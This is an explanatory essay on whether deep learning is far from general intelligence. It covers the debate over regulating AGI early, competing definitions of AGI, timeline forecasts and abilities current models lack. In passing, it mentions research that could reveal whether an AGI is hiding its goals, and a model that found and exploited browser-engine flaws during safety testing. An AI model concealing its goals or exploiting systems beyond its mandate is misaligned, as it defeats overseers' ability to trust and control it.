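# Is deep learning far from general intelligence? The case for waiting to regulate AI, and the evidence on timelines

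## The argument that AI is too far off to regulate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people do, though exact definitions vary. Some people want governments to write rules for AGI before anyone builds it. Others make the argument from distance, which is that AGI is so far off that such rules would be premature. This argument applies only to rules aimed at AGI, so a person can make it and still want strict rules for the AI that already exists.

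The argument is older than the current boom in AI. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord draws on an essay by Helen Toner to describe how the debate has changed. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI milestone will arrive. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, people with "long timelines" saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next 30 years and thought any work on controlling advanced AI was premature. Many who hold long timelines now speak of 10 or 20 years.

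### How current systems work

All leading AI systems come from deep learning. Engineers build a large network of simple units in layers, feed it examples, and let an algorithm adjust the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses the example of image recognition, where the first layers may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Nobody programs those features by hand, which is one reason researchers still have a poor understanding of how large networks work internally.

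A large language model is a network of this kind that works with text, and often with images and sound too. It is first pretrained on billions or trillions of examples, typically by predicting the next fragment of a passage. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

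A second stage refines the base model. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Human raters sometimes supply the reward, but for mathematics and programming, software can supply it by checking whether an answer is right or a program runs. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. In an example from the same report, two models are given a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground. The model that answers immediately gives "a sugar cube", while the one that reasons first works through a pencil and a candle before reaching the correct answer, a coffee bean.

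Automatic checking works well for clean tasks, which have a precise specification and a result that someone can verify quickly. It works badly for messy tasks, which are open-ended and give slow or unclear feedback. The head of a company, for example, may wait months to see the effect of a decision and may never learn whether it was right. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Wiblin (2026) lists how much progress on clean tasks carries over to messy ones as one of the four main uncertainties that divide people who expect AGI soon from those who do not.

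An AI agent is a model plus software that lets it act by giving it a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. A user gives the agent a goal, and it plans, takes a step, looks at the result and continues, with little human supervision.

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems produce original work at the top of some fields but still do poorly at some tasks that call for judgment. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. According to Wiblin, by July the best models often completed software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a 46% success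 rate in October on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, included tasks that demand judgment in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

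### Acemoglu, Alexander and the gunpowder engineer

In 2021, when AI could do far less, Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who later shared the 2024 Nobel prize, wrote an opinion article about these fears for the Washington Post. He listed well-known people who had warned about superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human), including Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. He answered that people should be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He argued that almost all progress had come on narrow tasks and had little to do with AGI, and that nothing in existing systems came close to true reasoning. He was concerned about lost jobs, surveillance, and damage to criminal justice and democratic debate. MIT News summarised the article as a case for oversight of how people apply AI.

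Acemoglu (2021) was more guarded in an academic paper that year, *Harms of AI*. He conceded that there was no conclusive evidence that AI's costs were imminent or substantial, but he thought it useful to understand them before they became hard or impossible to reverse. He also suggested that limiting them might take regulation. People who want early rules for AGI make much the same argument about a different harm.

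The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) released in audio on 29 July. His main objection was that present harm from a technology is no evidence against greater harm later, just as climate change's contribution to wildfires today is no evidence that it cannot cause famine in 2100. He also complained that Acemoglu's article contained no argument at all against fear of superintelligence. That is a little unfair, since the article's remark about narrow tasks does give a reason, though a brief one, to think AGI is far off.

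Much of this exchange concerned worry and research. Alexander wanted people who study AI's present harms to work with people who study its future ones. He said research on making AI transparent could show how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions and could later help reveal whether an AGI is hiding its goals. Acemoglu called for oversight by government and society, even though he dismissed superintelligence. Alexander took superintelligence seriously but had doubts about oversight of existing AI, and wondered whether the world would be better if the sixteenth-century Catholic Church had overseen the printing press. The distinction between research and law matters for the argument that AI is too far off to regulate, because a premature research programme wastes some money and talent, while a premature law also binds people who never agreed with it. An objection to one may therefore have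 little force against the other.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander answered some of the readers who took the argument further. Souf asked why anyone should put the chance of AGI within about 50 years at tens of percent rather than millionths of a percent, and objected to treating every advance in AI as a step along a single path to AGI. Dionysus imagined a military engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who correctly foresees city-destroying bombs but can do nothing useful about them.

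Alexander admitted to Souf that he had no convincing proof. He leaned towards starting from even odds, and thought that trends in computing, expert opinion and prediction markets would raise them, if anything. He also argued that the path was fairly direct, because human brains resemble rat brains but are much larger, and AI developers had recently produced essays, music and pictures by training one general learning method on different data. He thought a real breakthrough was most likely to be needed in motivation and attention, which keep a person working towards a goal.

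Acemoglu has since changed his view of the technology. In *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported him saying in August 2026 that only someone with their head in the sand could still call AI a "stochastic parrot", a machine that strings plausible words together without understanding. He praised its advances in coding and mathematical proof but said it needs "a lot of detailed babysitting". He still wants society to redirect AI towards helping workers, so his policy evidently did not depend on his low opinion of 2021's systems.

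### Four premises and a conclusion

Acemoglu's article and the readers' comments each contain pieces of the argument from distance. Assembled, it runs as follows.

1. Current AI systems lack general intelligence by a wide margin.
2. Closing the gap will take a long time.
3. People can do little that is useful so early.
4. Waiting costs less than acting now.

Therefore rules aimed at AGI should wait.

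Acemoglu's remarks on narrow tasks support the first premise, Souf's doubts support the second, and the gunpowder engineer supports the third. People often leave the fourth premise unstated. Each premise needs its own evidence, because a person can accept some and reject others.

The first premise is about what AI can do now and the second is about how fast it will improve, so a person can accept one without the other. Wiblin comes close to accepting the first, since he thinks models have gone only "from catastrophic failure to mere failure" at messy work. Yet he also finds it plausible that AI could fully automate AI research in 2028, which falls short of AGI on many definitions but could bring it much closer. Someone else might judge the remaining gap small but expect it to last for decades, because the missing abilities are hard to train with current methods. Wiblin suggests two such abilities,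 learning from few examples and original insight in research.

A person can also accept that AGI is distant but reject the third premise. Some useful work is slow, and if AGI arrives late, that work has time to produce results. Ord mentions founding research fields, training students and rising through a government department. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to consult them. This is good evidence that early preparation can be useful, but weaker evidence that early legislation can be, because a statute is harder to revise than a research agenda.

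Another of Alexander's readers, DYoshida, roughly accepted the first two premises but did not conclude that safety work should stop. DYoshida thought that enthusiasts vastly overstated the chance of near-term AGI, and disliked how they retreated, when challenged, to saying that even a small chance of disaster deserves study. But DYoshida did not think the work was misguided, and was glad that people were looking into it, as others look into deflecting asteroids. This amounts to rejecting the fourth premise, at least for research, because the research costs little and the possible loss is very large.

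The fourth premise can also hold if the second is false. A legislator might expect AGI within five years and still fear that a law written today would lock in the wrong requirements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

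The fourth premise bears most directly on the conclusion, and the other three are mainly reasons for believing it. Whether to regulate now depends on whether the disadvantages of waiting outweigh those of acting, however near or far off AGI is.

### Reading a forecast

People often state the second premise with a single year, such as "not before 2045". A careful forecaster instead gives a probability distribution, which divides 100% probability among all possible dates, including "never". The table shows an invented example, written as if in December 2026.

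| AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2031 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031 to 2037 | 20% | 30% |
| 2038 to 2045 | 20% | 50% |
| 2046 to 2070 | 25% | 75% |
| 2071 to 2100 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2100, or never | 10% | 100% |

The median date is when the running total of probability reaches 50%, here the end of 2045. This forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by then. The spread shows how unsure the forecaster is, and is often expressed as an 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability. Here it runs from the start of 2031 to the end of 2100. The most likely single years are 2031 to 2037, but the median is well after them because of the long tail of late dates. Each of those years has a chance of nearly 3%, compared with 2.5% for each year from 2038 to 2045.

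Real forecasts have a similar shape. Ord reproduces one by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading voice for short timelines. It covers the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. For AI powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals, Ord's own median is 2038, and his interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

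A distant median therefore does not make early arrival negligible. The forecaster in the table thinks AGI will probably take more than ten years, but also gives it a one in ten chance of arriving before 2031. If a protective measure takes four years from proposal to taking effect, then on this forecast there is a one in ten chance that it comes too late even if someone proposes it immediately. Ord compares officials who plan only for their preferred date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

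Whether one chance in ten justifies a particular rule depends on the burden the rule would impose and the harm it would prevent, which the fourth premise addresses. The same table also offers some support for the sceptic, since it places half of the probability after 2045. Ord thinks the leading companies, the governments in power and the core technology may all be different even by 2035. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. A rule that named the companies or methods of 2026 could be obsolete long before the system it was meant for existed.

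## What counts as general intelligence, and what "far" means

The first premise of the argument from distance is that current AI is far from general intelligence. Whether that is true depends on the definition, and definitions have differed from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to 1997, when Mark Gubrud wrote about systems that could rival the human brain and replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, which described AGI as able to learn to solve problems unknown to it when it was created. The book's definition therefore included what a machine can learn to do, as well as the work it can already do, which was Gubrud's criterion. People still disagree about which matters more.

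### The main definitions

One of the most demanding definitions comes from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition excludes aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and it concerns whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them. "Every task" includes physical work. A robot surgeon that outperformed all human surgeons but cost ten times as much would not qualify.

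The second definition, "full automation of labor", is about occupations rather than tasks, and it also considers only feasibility. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor arrives when this is true of every occupation.

Small changes in wording can make a definition much easier to meet. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, also uses the initials HLMI, but requires machines to outperform the median person paid to do each task on only 90% of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). Because of the word "most", a system could fail at nearly half of that work and still count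 as AGI.

Other definitions leave out physical work. Kokotajlo's milestone is AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which ignores cost but sets a very high standard. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 post by the business professor Ethan Mollick on One Useful Thing, uses a lower standard. It requires AI to match most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. Mollick points out that this excludes most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

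Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measure mental abilities instead of work. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches the breadth and strength of a well-educated adult's abilities. They take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on more than a century of test results, and adapt the tests psychologists give to people. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models on this scale.

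| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

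GPT-5's total of 57 does not measure how close it was to AGI in years or effort, because the last points may be much harder to gain than the first. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that cannot retain anything new from one session to the next loses only ten points, and he doubts that such a system is generally intelligent at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticizes averaging, because it lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. The score for each ability is also capped. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model would gain no points by proving the Riemann hypothesis. The cap fits the aim of Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and do not offer the score as a predictor of automation.

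An earlier Google DeepMind proposal, *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rates systems separately by performance and generality. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists its five performance levels above "No AI". An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the Go program AlphaGo is "Virtuoso Narrow AI", while the general systems of around 2024 are only "Emerging AGI". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scheme for treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five degrees of it.

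Burnell and colleagues, several of whom helped write the levels, now prefer a profile of a system's abilities to a single grade. They want to test AI on ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and compare its scores with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some tasks that most people can do. The researchers have not yet scored any system this way, and they report large gaps in the available tests.

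| Definition | What the AI must do | Human standard | Must it be cheaper? | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Yes | Yes |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation | Human workers | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans | No | Not stated |
| Kokotajlo's milestone | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts | No | No |
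| Mollick's definition | Most intellectual tasks on a computer | Most experts | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests of ten mental abilities | A well-educated adult | No | No |
| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Most cognitive tasks | Median skilled adult | No | Not required |

### How wording moved a forecast by 69 years

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. They used 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labor. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so the two groups should have held similar views. Each person gave three dates with a probability for each. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI, but not until 2116 for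 full automation of labor.

Both the size and the direction of the gap are strange. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than HLMI, but the researchers put it 69 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the same pattern in the 2016 survey, where the gap was 77 years. In the 2022 survey it was 104 years.

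Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the other question, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Some may have pictured physical work only when asked about jobs, or forecast adoption rather than feasibility despite the instructions.

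Another change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive by a given year. The 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

A sceptic could quote the 2116 date from this survey as evidence that AGI is very distant, and someone who wants early rules could quote its 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. Neither number deserves much trust by itself. Grace and colleagues count such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

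### Narrow and general AI

In 2021 Acemoglu dismissed fears of superintelligence partly because almost all progress had come on narrow tasks. In his Astral Codex Ten reply to readers, Alexander argued that "narrow" and "general" may be useful words but do not describe two deeply different kinds of thing. His example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that began as a learning algorithm and became a Go-playing algorithm by playing against itself many times. The Go-playing algorithm is narrow, and anyone who looks only at it will see no route to general intelligence. But the learning algorithm also learned chess, becoming world champion within a day, and then shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It could not have learned to invent rockets, because it needed a game it could play against itself. Alexander concluded that the learning algorithm was neither completely narrow nor completely general.

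He contrasted it with a formula for deciding who gets parole. Asking such a formula to play chess makes no sense, so it can't be called bad at chess. Alexander expected learning algorithms to take on a wider range of tasks step by step, from one board game to all of them, then video games, skills such as writing and art, whole careers, and finally the pursuit of long-term goals in the world. In 2021 he thought the field had reached writing and art.

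Large language models complicate his contrast because the trained result is broad too. The same finished model can draft a contract, write a program and discuss chess. It mainly lacks the other half of AlphaZero, the ability to keep learning, since it does not automatically update its underlying knowledge when it meets something new. That is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. The AI researcher François Chollet considers learning the essential half. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, however many skills it already has (Aguilera Briones, 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*).

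Chollet's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI agent into an unfamiliar game without instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard procedure, which erases the model's reasoning after every move. With a custom setup that preserved the reasoning, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. So the model could learn a new game very well within one session if it could keep its earlier reasoning. Neither score measures whether it would retain that skill a month later.

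AI's successes and failures in 2026 are also hard to sort into narrow and general. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. Yet an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). This AI could attempt the job, so it was not narrow in the way that the parole formula is. It did the job badly, which DeepMind's scheme counts as low performance, separate from a lack of breadth.

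The shop's failure matters more under some definitions of general intelligence than others. HLMI requires machines to do every task better than people, so one such failure shows that it has not arrived. Under OpenAI's definition, a single failure proves little, but a general weakness at messy work would be decisive, because so much paid work is messy. Hendrycks and colleagues' test does not include running a business.

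### Self-awareness and the submarine

Some people think a machine must be self-aware to be generally intelligent. One of Alexander's readers, Eugene Norman, was sure that narrow AI would not lead to superintelligence because "There's no becoming self aware in the algorithms". If he is right, success at more tasks does not bring AGI any closer.

Alexander answered that he had no idea what self-awareness is, and doubted that it was an extra component programmers would have to add. He also thought it hardly mattered, because computers without it already beat people at chess and Go and wrote decent essays, and he expected them to manage anything else that supposedly requires it. He cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether a computer can think to asking whether a submarine can swim. Alexander added that a submarine could destroy you with a nuclear missile even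 if an engineer proved that nothing in its engine or reactor amounts to swimming.

This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the lack of self-awareness as a reason not to worry. Stuart Russell makes the same point in a passage that AI Impacts showed to its respondents, saying that the main concern is not "spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. Self-knowledge is still useful, though, because an agent that cannot tell when a task is beyond its ability will make a poor shopkeeper. Goertzel's book included "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" in its description of AGI, and Burnell and colleagues include metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control it. Testers can measure this by what a system does, without settling whether it has any inner experience. If Norman meant an ability of this kind, his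 objection is reasonable, but it describes a gap that developers could close.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. Both lead companies that profit from enthusiasm about AI.

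Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues more carefully that AGI came years earlier. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in a 2023 essay that it was already here. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Predicting the next word well requires a lot of knowledge about the world, so training for that one task produced a system that people could ask to do almost anything. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such division between language and reasoning.

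This argument works if "general" refers only to breadth. Most of the definitions above also require a level of performance, and the evidence that models meet them is mixed. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, warned that even a perfect score on that test would not prove AGI. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, which is close to Chollet's view. Goertzel used Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. His remark has counted for less since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. That month Mollick tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 against his own modest definition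 and called it "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

Others think the term is no longer worth arguing about. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that days before Brockman's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that nobody had defined AGI well and dismissed it as "an irrelevant marketing term" at best. The definition once had legal force because the arrival of AGI would have triggered a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Huxiu reports that the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date, and that Brockman now describes AGI as more of a spiritual concept.

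Aguilera Briones tested how much the choice of definition matters by judging one claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It passed only where the definition measured performance on tasks. It failed under DeepMind's levels, Hendrycks and colleagues' tests and Chollet's learning efficiency, and he could not settle it for economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He explains that the results differ because the definitions measure different quantities. He did all the scoring himself, so another judge might differ on details.

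People who measure different things can agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether it is AGI. Huxiu's article is therefore wrong to treat the disagreement as proof that AGI has not arrived, on the grounds that the dispute would end if it had. The disagreement doesn't make the word meaningless either, because many of the definitions are clear enough to apply. The first premise of the argument from distance is false by Agüera y Arcas's definition and doubtful by Mollick's, but much easier to defend if AGI means HLMI.

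### Three senses of "far"

A person who calls AGI "far" may mean that it requires discoveries nobody has made, that it will take many years, or that its effects on society are a long way off. AGI can be far in one of these senses and near in another, but people often switch between them without noticing.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks AGI is a few years away but still requires discoveries. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in October 2026 he predicted it for 2028 or 2029. In April he had named continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved problems. The two statements are consistent if he expects the solutions soon. He has also acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments take the technology more seriously, which is a reason to be cautious about his dates. Still, a list of missing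 abilities does not show that AGI will take decades unless there is also evidence that such problems take decades to solve.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose a company already had software that could do every cognitive task, and lacked only the cheap robots and chips needed to meet the definition of HLMI. The company would need no new discoveries, but building the factories could take many years.

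AGI could also arrive soon but have most of its effects much later. Businesses may take a long time to adopt what a laboratory can build, so we can't infer when AGI will be widely used from a forecast of when it will be feasible. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a general technology transforms society only if it also keeps improving, spreads throughout the economy and leads to complementary inventions.

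Systems that are not AGI by most definitions can still have serious effects. OpenAI rated Astra as the first model to reach the "critical" level of its safety framework for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. During testing, it found and used two such flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's browser. Yet the same model failed at more than half of AutomationBench. Even someone who expects AGI in 2060 has no reason to postpone rules against AI-assisted hacking until then.

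## What current systems still lack

People who think AI is far from general intelligence usually argue that general intelligence requires some ability that today's training methods will not produce. They most often name learning on the job, learning from few examples, having a model of how the world works, generalising far from the training data, reliability, and original insight. If any one of these is essential and current methods cannot produce it, the first premise of the argument from distance is true, however impressive AI is in other ways.

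### Learning on the job

People get better at a job as they do it. AI researchers call this continual learning, and today's language models do little of it. A model keeps what it learns from a user only while the conversation remains in its context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues against very short timelines mainly because models don't learn on the job as people do. He describes spending over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help with essays, and rates them 5 out of 10 at these tasks. His human editors notice what he and the audience like and steadily improve, but a model starts every session with the same abilities. Patel compares this to a saxophone class in which each student leaves after their first mistake and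 the next gets only written notes on what went wrong, so nobody learns to play, however good the notes. He gives even odds that AI will learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

Patel found that when a model tries to remedy this by summarising each session and carrying the summary forward, the summaries often lose what matters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

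In 2025 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, went further and argued that language models imitate what people have written instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and that general intelligence will need a different kind of system. Readers of Astral Codex Ten debated a similar claim in 2026. One argued that no amount of reinforcement learning can turn an imitator into a continual learner, because a system has to learn continually from the start. Another suspected that the obstacles were mostly cost and convenience, and that companies would work harder on continual learning if their current approach began to falter.

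Patel has since changed his forecast much more than his view of what models lack. In December 2025, he wrote on his Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning might still take another five to ten years. By November 2026, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, he was predicting that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Yet Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but "can't be my video editor". He now expects AI to become very good at AI research and that research to supply the missing abilities. He therefore accepts something close to the first premise of the argument from distance but firmly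 rejects the second.

### Learning from few examples

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which makes the ability to learn from little experience essential. Even Alexander, who thought the path to AGI was fairly direct, conceded in his 2021 reply to readers on Astral Codex Ten that AI needed more experience than people do. AI had to play an enormous number of chess games to become good, while people need a few thousand. Children learn to walk in about a year and to talk after a year or two of listening. He thought this might simply be because the brain is a bigger network.

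The gap matters less where AI can generate its own training examples. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that a model can generate many mathematics problems, keep only the answers that pass a check, and train on those. AlphaZero mastered chess in only four hours because it could quickly play games against itself. Nobody can generate millions of realistic company mergers this way. According to the article, AI will probably need new paradigms before it can learn efficiently from small amounts of data.

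Patel still cites how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game as a key difference between people and AI. GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against this, although the model had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Current systems learn slowly from huge amounts of data during training, and can then learn quickly from a few examples within a session. This may be enough for work that resembles the training data, but it is a handicap in jobs that few people have written about.

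### A model of how the world works

A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict the results of its actions. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that predicting text cannot produce a good world model. Infants learn about objects and gravity by watching and touching things, and people write down little of this knowledge. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build systems that learn from video and other sensory data.

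Vision tests gave him some support in mid-2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 visual questions across 17 tasks, such as counting tangled loops or connected shapes. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, answered 9 correctly, and Claude Fable 5 answered 3. Three human participants averaged 96.1%.

Newer models do much better on questions about space. *FlowBench* (November 2026) tested models and people on the positions of objects in real scenes. On relations, such as which of two objects is closer, GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2% of the time and people 87.2%. On distance thresholds, such as how many objects are near another one, it scored 85.6% and people 71.3%. People had particular trouble when they had to imagine an object moving. They were right 84% of the time when the move left the answer unchanged but only 68.5% when it changed the answer, and they often answered as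 if nothing had moved. In simulated scenes, people beat all the models that had no special training for the task. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

These results make it hard to argue that language models have no usable representation of physical space. They don't refute LeCun's view, because answering a question about a scene is easier than acting in one for weeks, and he could reply that a world model is mainly useful for planning.

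### Generalising far from the training data

A system generalises when it handles cases that were not in its training data. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well to cases similar to their training examples but badly to cases far outside them. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and did much to make deep learning successful, made a similar point on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, when he said that models "just generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem.

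Patel found evidence for this in how AI companies spend their money. According to *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), a supply chain of firms builds practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. People do not have to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

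But a company could escape the dilemma by teaching a model enough skills in advance to do most paid work, which would satisfy OpenAI's definition of AGI, though not Chollet's. Or it could teach the model the skills of an AI researcher and use it to look for a better way for models to learn, which is roughly what Patel himself now expects.

It is also hard to measure how far a model generalises. The leading companies do not publish their training data, so when a model succeeds at an apparently new task, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has generalised or was trained on very similar examples.

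### Reliability

A system is reliable if it performs a task correctly every time, and reliability matters most in work with many steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and never corrects its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. A small improvement in reliability can therefore make an agent suddenly seem useful.

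*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer very easy questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to answer each original question wrongly at least once in four attempts. The researchers then made close variants, which gave 544 prompts in families of four.

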